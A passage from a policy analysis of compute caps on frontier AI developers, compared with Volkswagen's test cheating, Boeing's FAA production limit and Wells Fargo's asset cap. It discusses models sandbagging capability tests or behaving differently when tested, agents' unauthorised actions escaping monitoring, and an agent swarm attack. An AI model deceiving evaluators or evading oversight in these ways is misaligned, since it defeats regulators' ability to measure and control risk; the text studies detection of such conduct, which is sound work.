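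Splitting a run across several cloud companies can also make it less visible, because each company sees only part of the work. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. They would also have to verify who owns and controls the customer, and share the totals with each other or a regulator. Otherwise, a developer could stay below every warning level by using accounts at three different companies.

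Computing done abroad should count towards the cap of any developer the regulator has power over. The regulator could compare the number of chips the developer has bought or rented worldwide with the data centres it has declared. The regulator would have much less power if the developer moved its headquarters or gave its model weights to an independent foreign firm. Chip tracking might reveal where such work took place, but stopping it would require the other country's cooperation.

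### Volkswagen and the official test

If the cap depends on test results, a developer may tune its model to the tests. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. Its software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise an official emissions test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

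The cars passed laboratory tests for years. Evidence of the fraud emerged after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. In 2013, the university's researchers drove three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

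Even then, the company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found emissions still too high. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017, it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and the EU began requiring road tests for new types of car.

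An AI developer could cheat in the same deliberate way, for example by training a model to do badly on tests of AI research so that it stayed under a capability limit. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave differently in tests, even if nobody intended it to. Lifland and colleagues think testers could probably detect deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks. If its score jumped after a little training, it probably had the ability already. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that staff had trained the model to fail.

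A regulator would also need something like a road test, in which evaluators could compare a model's test behaviour with a privacy-protected sample of its ordinary work. A large difference would be a warning. Evaluators should also keep some tests secret and replace them often. To stop a developer from submitting one model and running another, evaluators could check a digital fingerprint of the tested weights against the weights on the company's servers.

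Volkswagen's evasions ended when regulators refused to approve its next cars. A cap gives an AI regulator a similar power, because the regulator can refuse to raise the limit until the developer explains a suspicious result. The regulator would need to be willing to do this before it had proof of fraud.

### Whether a leaky cap is worth having

No regulator could close all these gaps, but an imperfect cap could still slow the largest developers. They are the easiest to watch, since a company with 100,000 chips needs about 100 megawatts of power and cannot easily hide its data centres. By the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Most ways around a cap also cost money, slow the work or require many people to keep a secret.

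How much a cap still slows growth depends on whether a loophole works once or repeatedly. Suppose effective compute would grow 15-fold a year without a cap, and the cap is meant to hold growth to fourfold. In this example, distillation gives a developer a single tenfold gain, while another loophole triples the developer's effective compute every year.

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
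|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 15× | 225× | 3,375× |
| Cap without leaks | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| Cap with a single tenfold leak | 40× | 160× | 640× |
| Cap with a threefold leak every year | 12× | 144× | 1,728× |

In the first year, the one-time leak is larger than the growth the cap was supposed to prevent, though this comparison understates the cap's effect because an uncapped developer could also use distillation. By the third year, the developer has less than a fifth of the effective compute it would have had without a cap. The yearly leak starts smaller but eventually weakens the cap more. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore concentrate on loopholes that keep working, such as data stockpiled during every hold and uncounted improvements in methods.

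But slowing the largest developers is only part of the cap's purpose. If a company hides its strongest model, evaluators will examine a weaker one, and the regulator may raise the cap because of results that don't measure the hidden model's danger. Regulators certified Volkswagen cars that exceeded pollution limits because emissions rules had a similar flaw. A loophole can also help the least scrupulous company gain on competitors that obey the cap, which may tempt them to cheat too.

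Secret models undermine a cap more than some error in counting FLOP does, because evaluators still see a miscounted model and can notice that it is stronger than expected. The regulator's first priority should therefore be a complete list of a developer's large models, released or not, even if the compute figure for each is uncertain by 30%.

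## Deciding when to raise or lift a cap: Boeing and Wells Fargo

Once a regulator can count what a developer uses, it has to decide when the developer may use more. Two American regulators have each faced a similar decision about one large company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, and has since raised the limit in small steps. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, barred Wells Fargo from increasing its total assets for more than seven years, then removed the limit all at once. Neither agency had used such a measure before.

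### Boeing's monthly limit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing from the plug. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The agency also found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with the way it removed parts.

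Shortly after the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. In *Press Conference on Boeing’s Roadmap for Continuous Improvement* later that year, FAA head Whitaker said the agency would approve no increase "until we're satisfied". Boeing had just presented a plan to improve training, supervise suppliers more closely, strengthen anonymous reporting and do production jobs in the right order. The FAA also required a safety management system, a structured procedure for finding hazards and managing risk.

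To check whether the plan was working, the FAA put more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit, added inspections at critical points in production, and asked employees what had changed. The FAA could refuse any increase in the monthly rate, and it could also hold back a single aircraft because it certified every MAX before the plane could enter service. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume this final certification after more than six years.

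The FAA also monitored performance measures. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports a Boeing spokesperson's statement that the company had prepared for its first increase using goals it set with the FAA. The measures in Boeing's plan included workers' proficiency, parts shortages, rework hours per aircraft, and jobs unfinished when an aircraft left final assembly. These measures let a regulator act before an accident. Missing bolts can stay hidden until a panel comes off in flight, but rework and unfinished jobs accumulate within weeks when a factory is going too fast.

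On 17 October 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 aircraft a month. It said its inspectors had conducted "extensive reviews" of the production lines, but it did not give the values of the performance measures. Shepardson and Catchpole of Reuters wrote that the agency had lifted the cap, while Yamat and Funk described a higher limit. The following May, The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* still described a cap of 42. Boeing went through another FAA review before moving to 47, which fits a higher limit better than a lifted cap.

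Boeing completed that review in May 2026. It had first tested its production system at 47 aircraft a month, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), chief executive Kelly Ortberg called the performance indicators "very positive", again without giving figures. He had told investors to expect the monthly rate to rise by five aircraft about every six months.

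The factory did not keep up with that schedule. In September, Ortberg said that Boeing could not make wings fast enough to build 47 aircraft a month consistently. By late October, he expected production to stabilize at that rate only in 2027 and to rise to 52 a month in the second half of that year, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Boeing delivered 363 MAX aircraft in the first nine months of 2026, or about 40 a month, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Won’t Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says*.

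| Period | FAA limit per month | What mainly held production back |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to early 2025 | 38 | Investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 to October 2025 | 38 | The limit |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 42 | Probably the limit, once production had reached it |
| Since May 2026 | 47, after an FAA review | Wing production |

The limit of 38 was in force for 21 months, but Boeing didn't reach it until the second quarter of 2025. The limit therefore held back production for at most six and a half months.

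### Wells Fargo's frozen balance sheet

Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. Other scandals followed in car loans and mortgages. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that total (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

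The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) measures assets with figures that the bank already had to report. Each quarter, the Fed averages the bank's assets over that quarter and the previous one, then compares the result with the total at the end of 2017. If assets averaged $1.93 trillion in one quarter and $1.97 trillion in the next, the bank would be just within the limit, but its assets would have to fall to about $1.93 trillion in the third. This method leaves room for a sudden inflow of deposits and makes it pointless to shrink for a single day at the end of the quarter. An AI regulator could average inference compute in the same way, but not training compute per model, because a developer cannot make up for one oversized model by training a small one afterwards.

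The order set conditions the bank had to meet before it could grow again. Within 60 days, it had to submit two plans, one to make its board of directors more effective and one to improve its control of legal and operational risks. The first plan had to make senior managers accountable, give risk staff independence from the businesses they checked, and tie pay to risk objectives. The second had to include ways to test whether the controls worked and a review of how the bank compensated customers it had harmed.

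The Fed had to accept both plans in writing. The bank then had to carry them out and hire outside experts, acceptable to the Fed, to review the result. The Fed had to approve the scope of the review before it began. Finally, the Fed's San Francisco branch and its supervision director in Washington both had to agree that the bank had met every condition. Fed chair Jerome Powell later promised that the full board would vote as well.

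In 2018, Wells Fargo's executives told investors they expected to finish by the end of the year. The Fed rejected their plans several times, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The chief executive stepped down in early 2019, and the bank took six months to find a successor, Charlie Scharf. His team submitted a plan in 2020 and the outside review in 2024. The review was originally due by 30 September 2018, though the Fed could extend the deadline. The bank needed roughly two years to produce the plan and about four more to carry it out and have it reviewed. The Fed then took up to about a year and a half to decide.

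The Fed's board considered the outside assessments and made its own before voting on 30 May 2025 to remove the limit, which it did four days later (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order remained in force. A second outside review had to examine whether the improvements worked and would last as part of the bank's ordinary business. The Fed ended the whole order on 5 March 2026, after the bank had completed both reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026).

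### What the freeze cost

InvestmentNews reports that, by one measure, the cap cost Wells Fargo about $39 billion in profit, or more than $5 billion a year. That is 13 times the $3 billion the bank agreed to pay in 2020 to settle federal investigations of its sales practices. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who co-wrote a study of the cap, estimates that the lost business equaled 2.2% of all deposits at American banks, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*.

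Such estimates depend on how fast the bank would have grown otherwise, and the cap did not always restrain it. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that in early 2018 the bank pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions because of the cap. But *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo* reports that it ended the year with assets $56 billion below their end-2017 level. More than five years after the cap was imposed, Scharf told investors that it was not a material limitation at the time, because of trends in deposits and loan demand, but that "it has been and it will be again", according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

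The cap hurt Wells Fargo most in 2020, when interest rates fell. Banks usually respond to falling rates by lending more, but the cap left Wells Fargo little room to do so. Its net interest income fell 18% in the second quarter, and its finance chief estimated that the damage might have been half as large without the cap, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*. The bank had lost more than $200 billion in market value since 2018, though much of that loss came during the pandemic and the cap cannot account for all of it.

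The freeze could also have hurt people who had nothing to do with the scandal. In March 2020, Congress approved emergency loans for small businesses, to be made through banks. Wells Fargo announced on 5 April that the cap limited it to $10 billion of applications, according to Price of Reuters. Three days later, the Fed stopped counting these loans, and those from a second emergency programme, towards the cap while the programmes ran. The bank had to pass the benefits to the Treasury or to approved non-profit organisations (Federal Reserve, 2020).

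*Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion* reports that, after the cap ended, the bank's assets rose by $82 billion in one quarter and passed $2 trillion for the first time. Securities, trading assets and loans led the growth. A few months earlier, a Citigroup analyst had argued that weak demand was limiting new lending more than the cap was, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*. Both observations could be right, since a bank can buy securities even when few customers want loans.

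### Whether the caps caused the improvement

A binding cap removes the reward for rushing. Aircraft makers receive most of a customer's payment on delivery, and Boeing was deep in debt, so it had a strong reason to build more aircraft. Once it had reached the cap of 38 a month, building faster would have brought in no more money. To earn more, it had to convince the FAA that the factory was ready for a higher rate. Fines give a company much less reason to fix its factory. The FAA sought $3.1 million for a series of alleged safety violations around the time of the accident, which is about what Boeing's commercial aircraft division now takes in every 40 minutes.

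Some evidence suggests that the factory improved. Ortberg said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had fallen by 40% since the start of 2025. He said in May that Boeing's Renton factory could not build 57 aircraft a month, the rate Boeing had once hoped to reach, with its current safety and quality processes. If so, Boeing has kept the new processes even though they reduce the factory's capacity.

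But the cap was only one of many changes. The FAA had sent in more inspectors and was certifying every MAX itself, Boeing had replaced its senior leaders, and senators were questioning the company about its production rate. The cap did not restrain production in 2024, so any effect it had that year was indirect, perhaps by discouraging plans for faster growth. The rework figures come from Boeing and cover a period when all these pressures were present.

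The Wells Fargo cap lasted longer and restrained the company more than Boeing's did, so it is more likely to have mattered. InvestmentNews reports that it became almost the only thing investors asked about, and no single fine could have kept their attention for seven years. But according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Grew Assets by 11% After Fed Lifted Asset Cap*, the bank also had to comply with 13 other regulatory orders. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credits management, the bank's board and strict supervision. The bank submitted the plan that eventually succeeded about two years after the cap took effect, and by then it had a new chief executive. Nobody can tell from one bank whether the cap helped bring about the change in leadership or whether the new leaders would have done the same work without it.

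Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters doubted that the bank had improved enough and urged the Fed to restore the cap (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2025). They called the cap a valuable tool for focusing the bank's leaders, but listed three actions that other regulators took in the nine months before the Fed lifted it. Regulators required the bank to correct its controls against money laundering, fined its investment advisers $35 million, and sued Wells Fargo and two rivals, accusing them of failing to protect customers from payment fraud.

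Warren and Waters also suspected that the bank had begun to return to its old behavior once the end of the cap was in sight. They cited a survey by a union-backed group of bank workers, in which 84% of branch staff worried about pressure from sales goals. The group was campaigning against the bank, so the survey is weak evidence of a decline, but the concern is reasonable. A company has a particular incentive to behave well while a regulator is deciding whether to let it grow, and the regulator can see how it behaves without that incentive only after the decision.

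### When to raise a cap

The Fed's list of conditions gave Wells Fargo a much clearer target than the FAA's "until we're satisfied" gave Boeing. The Fed still had to judge whether the plans were acceptable and the review satisfactory, so Wells Fargo, like Boeing, had to pass an evaluation, not just complete one. Even so, when the conditions are named, the company knows what to work on, and it is harder for the regulator to invent a new objection at the last minute or to give in without a reason.

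The public also needs to see why a regulator raised a cap. Warren and Waters complained that the Fed had justified its decision with a "vague two-page order" and asked for five years of its examination reports. An AI regulator would have to withhold some details, such as how a model helped testers break into a network. It could still disclose which evaluations the developer had completed, what remained unresolved, and why the regulator considered the risk acceptable.

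Under the Fed's order, Wells Fargo could grow again after putting its plans into practice and completing the first review, but the order ended only after a second review had tested whether the changes would last. An AI developer could adopt a plan to monitor all its agents and still leave gaps like those METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI, so before raising a cap, a regulator should ask how the monitoring has worked over a period of ordinary use, including how many unauthorised actions it caught and how quickly staff responded.

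Unlike a fixed waiting period, this requirement would last longer if performance were poor. The regulator could also measure the period in monitored agent-hours instead of months, so that a developer whose agents are used more would gather the evidence sooner. But it should count only use close to the current limit. If Boeing had built 25 aircraft a month for a year, the FAA would have learned little about how well the factory would run at 38. Similarly, a developer that is allowed to run 10 million tasks a day but runs only 1 million has not shown that its staff can handle alerts from 10 million.

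Boeing's small increases are harder to copy for AI. The increase from 38 to 42 aircraft a month was 10.5%, and the one to 47 was 12%. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows 10.5% in two weeks, and no regulator could repeat a months-long review that often. Increases in an AI cap have to be larger, so each decision must rest on less experience with models close to the next size.

Boeing's trial at 47 a month may be a more useful precedent. Under a deployment cap, a regulator could let a developer run at the next level for a week with extra monitoring, then have it return to the old level while reviewers study the results. This would reveal overloaded safeguards before the higher level became permanent. A trial of a larger training run is riskier, because it creates the model that the reviewers have yet to assess.

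### The cost of waiting

Under a fixed cap, a company falls further below the size it would have reached each year, because the market keeps growing. If a bank would have grown by 5% a year, seven years without growth leave it at 71% of that size. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a capped AI developer would have, after six months, about a quarter of the effective compute it would have had without the cap. A cap on AI would therefore put far more pressure on a company to meet the release condition quickly, and would need no extra penalty for delay.

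The regulator would face the same pressure. The Fed took between five and 17 months to decide after it received the outside review of Wells Fargo. At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute could grow between threefold and 46-fold in that time, and few governments would want to explain such a wait if the developer had done everything asked of it. The regulator should have a deadline for its decision. If it misses the deadline, the cap should stay where it is, but the regulator should have to state publicly which evidence is missing or what caused the delay.

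A cap also needs a rule for exceptions, because a regulator may have to grant one within days. The Fed exempted a single kind of loan for a limited time and made Wells Fargo give up the benefits. An AI regulator might use similar terms to exempt inference for vaccine research during an epidemic. If the developer could profit from the exception or use the results to improve its models, it would have a reason to seek more exceptions.

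### When to lower or lift a cap

The Fed's order allowed it to impose further restrictions if Wells Fargo made too little progress. The Fed repeatedly rejected the bank's plans but kept the limit at its end-2017 level throughout. A company is unlikely to worry about a regulator's power to tighten a cap if the regulator never seems willing to use it.

In October 2024, another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), put a more explicit threat in its order against TD Bank, which had let hundreds of millions of dollars from drug trafficking and other crimes pass through its accounts. The OCC stopped the bank's American assets from growing, and can make it shrink them by up to 7% if it misses the deadlines for reform, according to OCC (2024). At Wells Fargo, a cut of that size would have been about $137 billion. The OCC's head had also warned banks before the cap,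 saying in January 2023 that the agency would actively consider growth limits for those that did not fix known problems on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

An AI regulator could set its own grounds for lowering a cap, such as a serious incident, a false compute record, or a finding that an evaluation had missed a dangerous ability. It should be able to lower the cap at once and hear the company's objections afterwards, because a mistaken cut would usually set the company back by a few weeks of growth. It should also be more lenient with developers that report incidents, perhaps imposing a short hold instead of the lower cap it would impose for a hidden incident.

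Lowering a cap works much better for deployment than for training. A developer can switch off half its agents within minutes, much as Cruise halved its robotaxi fleet when California asked. But if the regulator cuts the training limit from 4 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26 FLOP, a model already trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP still exists. The rule would also have to specify whether the developer may keep using that model, who may access its weights, and whether it may help train a successor.

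Lifting a cap is a different decision from raising it. The Fed could remove Wells Fargo's limit because other rules for large banks would still apply, and the rest of the Fed's order stayed in force for another nine months. An AI developer's evidence that one model is safe is much weaker evidence about a model 100 times larger, so each new size needs a fresh decision. A regulator should lift the cap only when another rule, such as a licence for every large training run, would serve the same purpose. Until then, it should call each increase a new limit and publish the figure, to avoid the confusion over what the FAA did in October 2025.

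### What does not transfer to AI

A fixed limit on training compute loosens as methods improve. Boeing's limit of 42 a month has a more stable meaning because a 737 MAX built in 2026 is much the same as one built in 2024, and a dollar of bank assets changes in value only slowly. If training methods became three times as efficient each year and a compute limit stayed unchanged for seven years, as the Fed's limit on Wells Fargo did, a model trained at the limit would be equivalent to one trained with about 2,200 times as much compute using the original methods.

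Boeing and Wells Fargo also had known faults with known remedies. Mechanics know how to fit bolts and record which parts they have removed, and most banks open accounts only for people who ask for them. The difficulty was getting a large company to do these things reliably. But nobody yet knows how to show that a much more capable AI model is safe, so even a well-managed developer willing to spend any amount might be unable to meet the condition.

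At least at first, Boeing and Wells Fargo were operating at scales they had already reached. Boeing had briefly built more than 50 MAX aircraft a month before the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the Fed froze Wells Fargo at its existing size. A nuclear operator raising power in steps at least has a design that specifies full power. By contrast, each increase in an AI cap would allow models larger than any that people have operated, and the developer's record with smaller models would be a less reliable guide to the larger ones.

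The regulators had a great deal of power before they imposed the caps. Boeing could not deliver a MAX without certification. The Fed already received regular reports of Wells Fargo's assets and could examine the bank, and it made every director sign the order. American AI regulators have no similar powers, and the evaluators now inside OpenAI work there under agreements with the company.

Investigators could also document failures at both companies, which gave the regulators a reason to limit them and a list of things to repair. A general cap on AI would apply to developers that had done nothing wrong, so the condition for lifting it would have to describe what a safe developer does instead of what a particular company must fix.

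The FAA had legal power over Boeing and had supervised it for decades, yet the NTSB found the agency ineffective in making the company fix a problem that had occurred repeatedly before the door plug came off. An AI regulator would have to recognise less familiar problems with newer staff, so it should expect to raise the cap wrongly at some point and needs to be able to reverse the decision quickly.

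## Who could impose a cap, and how rivals would respond

A cap needs someone with the power to refuse an increase. The FAA had that power over Boeing because no 737 MAX could enter service without the agency's certification. In AI, a single company, a group of companies, a national government or several governments acting together could refuse an increase. In 2026, people inside and outside the industry argued publicly about whether any of them should slow AI down.

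### The dispute over pacing

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published in the summer of 2026, urged the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed it, including Amodei and Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Another, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, would like companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in.

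On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei wanted this because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI would behave. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research would therefore greatly reduce the risk.

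Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

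The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that competition was making AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially on a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

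### A company acting alone

A company can cap itself without a new law, because it controls its own chips and staff. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

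Anthropic alone decides what would satisfy the cap's conditions, and no outsider can stop the company from restarting early. It also now has public shareholders. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that the company listed on the Nasdaq in November after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests.

If a company caps itself, rivals can use the delay to catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a cap is therefore unlikely to last long unless other companies adopt it too.

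### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how companies could pause together. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, publishes no related research, and restricts access to similar models that customers already use. Other developers hear about the failure and take the same steps. They all resume only after the danger has been analysed, safeguards are in place, and the models have been shown to meet a safety threshold. The paper suggests that this threshold might need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

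Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
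| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They think a law should eventually require pausing, but in 2023 they considered the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would work well and what companies might accept. The auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and would be less biased than a company testing itself. But courts rarely force a company to keep such a promise, so a developer could break the contract, pay the penalty and continue, unless the penalty were a large share of its revenue.

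The scheme also gives companies a reason to manipulate the tests. A developer that is behind might try to trigger a pause so it can catch up, while the leader might trigger one to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers, since staging a false alarm would probably require help from several teams.

Coordinated pausing starts when a model fails a test, so a dangerous model that nobody has tested properly would not trigger a pause. The mutual auditor could instead run a cap, with each developer promising not to train above a stated limit until the auditor confirmed that the evaluations were complete. Developers would then have a reason to help the auditor finish, whereas under coordinated pausing they benefit if the auditor finds nothing.

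### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that if competitors agreed on how quickly to develop their products, a court could see that as an agreement to limit output.

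A good safety argument might not protect a cap agreed among companies from an antitrust challenge. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Companies would face less legal risk if they paid for safety research together but each set its own development schedule. A statute on joint research gives such projects some protection, though Holland & Knight considers it only partial.

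Alaga and Schuett hoped that separate contracts with an auditor would avoid the antitrust problem, but said they were not antitrust experts. American courts sometimes find that rivals had an agreement even though each dealt only with a middleman. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Toys "R" Us had organised an illegal boycott, in which each toy maker agreed to restrict sales to warehouse clubs on condition that its competitors did the same. AI developers would probably want the same condition before accepting a cap.

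Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

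By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

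The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to official guidance from 2014 that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this guidance covers technical warnings and may not extend to the pace of development or the timing of releases. The department can also review a planned collaboration and say whether it intends to object, but its answer would not stop consumers from suing.

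A cap set by law would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey a regulator's limit have not agreed on it with each other.

### What national governments can do now

In June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards (thezvi, *AI #173*). Export controls can therefore stop a deployment, but they don't include a schedule of evaluations that would let it expand again in steps. Lifland and colleagues believe the government could already, with very little preparation, require companies to pace development. They offer little legal argument for this and expect that some versions of the requirement would need approval from Congress.

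The European Union has clearer powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to test models, ask a developer under Article 93 of the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could try to use Article 93 to keep a dangerous model off the European market until testers had finished evaluating it. Using it to limit scaling would be much harder, because it applies to one model at a time, and only if that model is for sale in Europe. A developer could keep training larger models and sell them elsewhere. A general limit would probably need new legislation.

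The state laws in California, New York and Illinois would give a regulator useful information but don't limit growth.

Anthropic proposed stronger federal rules in June. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the FAA as a template. A qualified outsider would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The government could use that power to cap deployment, permitting wider release as further evaluations finished. But the power would not stop a company from training a larger model or using one internally.

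OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, would also require an evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed a deadline. The proposal therefore requires only testing, and it works only if the evaluator has enough staff to meet its deadlines.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) comes closer to proposing a cap. It proposes limits on the pace of frontier AI and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A new model would wait 60 to 90 days before helping with that work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. If the agency had to extend it until the evaluations were complete, the wait would become a cap on the models used for research.

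| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Could it support a cap? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | No, they require disclosure and reporting |
| EU AI Act | In force | Partly, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale |
| American export controls | In force | Partly, because they can stop access to a model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, it asks for internal controls and audits |
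| OpenAI's June blueprint | Proposal | No, because the evaluator cannot block release |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Yes for deployment, no for training |
| Amodei's November outline | Proposal | Yes, if completed evaluations end the waiting period |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Proposal | Yes, if completed evaluations raise its growth bounds |

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, which set no deadlines, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to check its controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout, and that every frontier developer already had safety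 teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight.

The administration added deadlines on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to CNA (2026).

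These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but there is no penalty if it hasn't. The accord also sets no limit on compute, capability or deployment. It would help a future cap most through its auditors, who could learn to check compute records before a law relied on their checks.

A federal law imposing a cap would be hard to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto a bill. Federal legislation could also take powers away from the states. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi argues that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. The post also reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the bill's wording appears intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous deployments.

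### An international agreement

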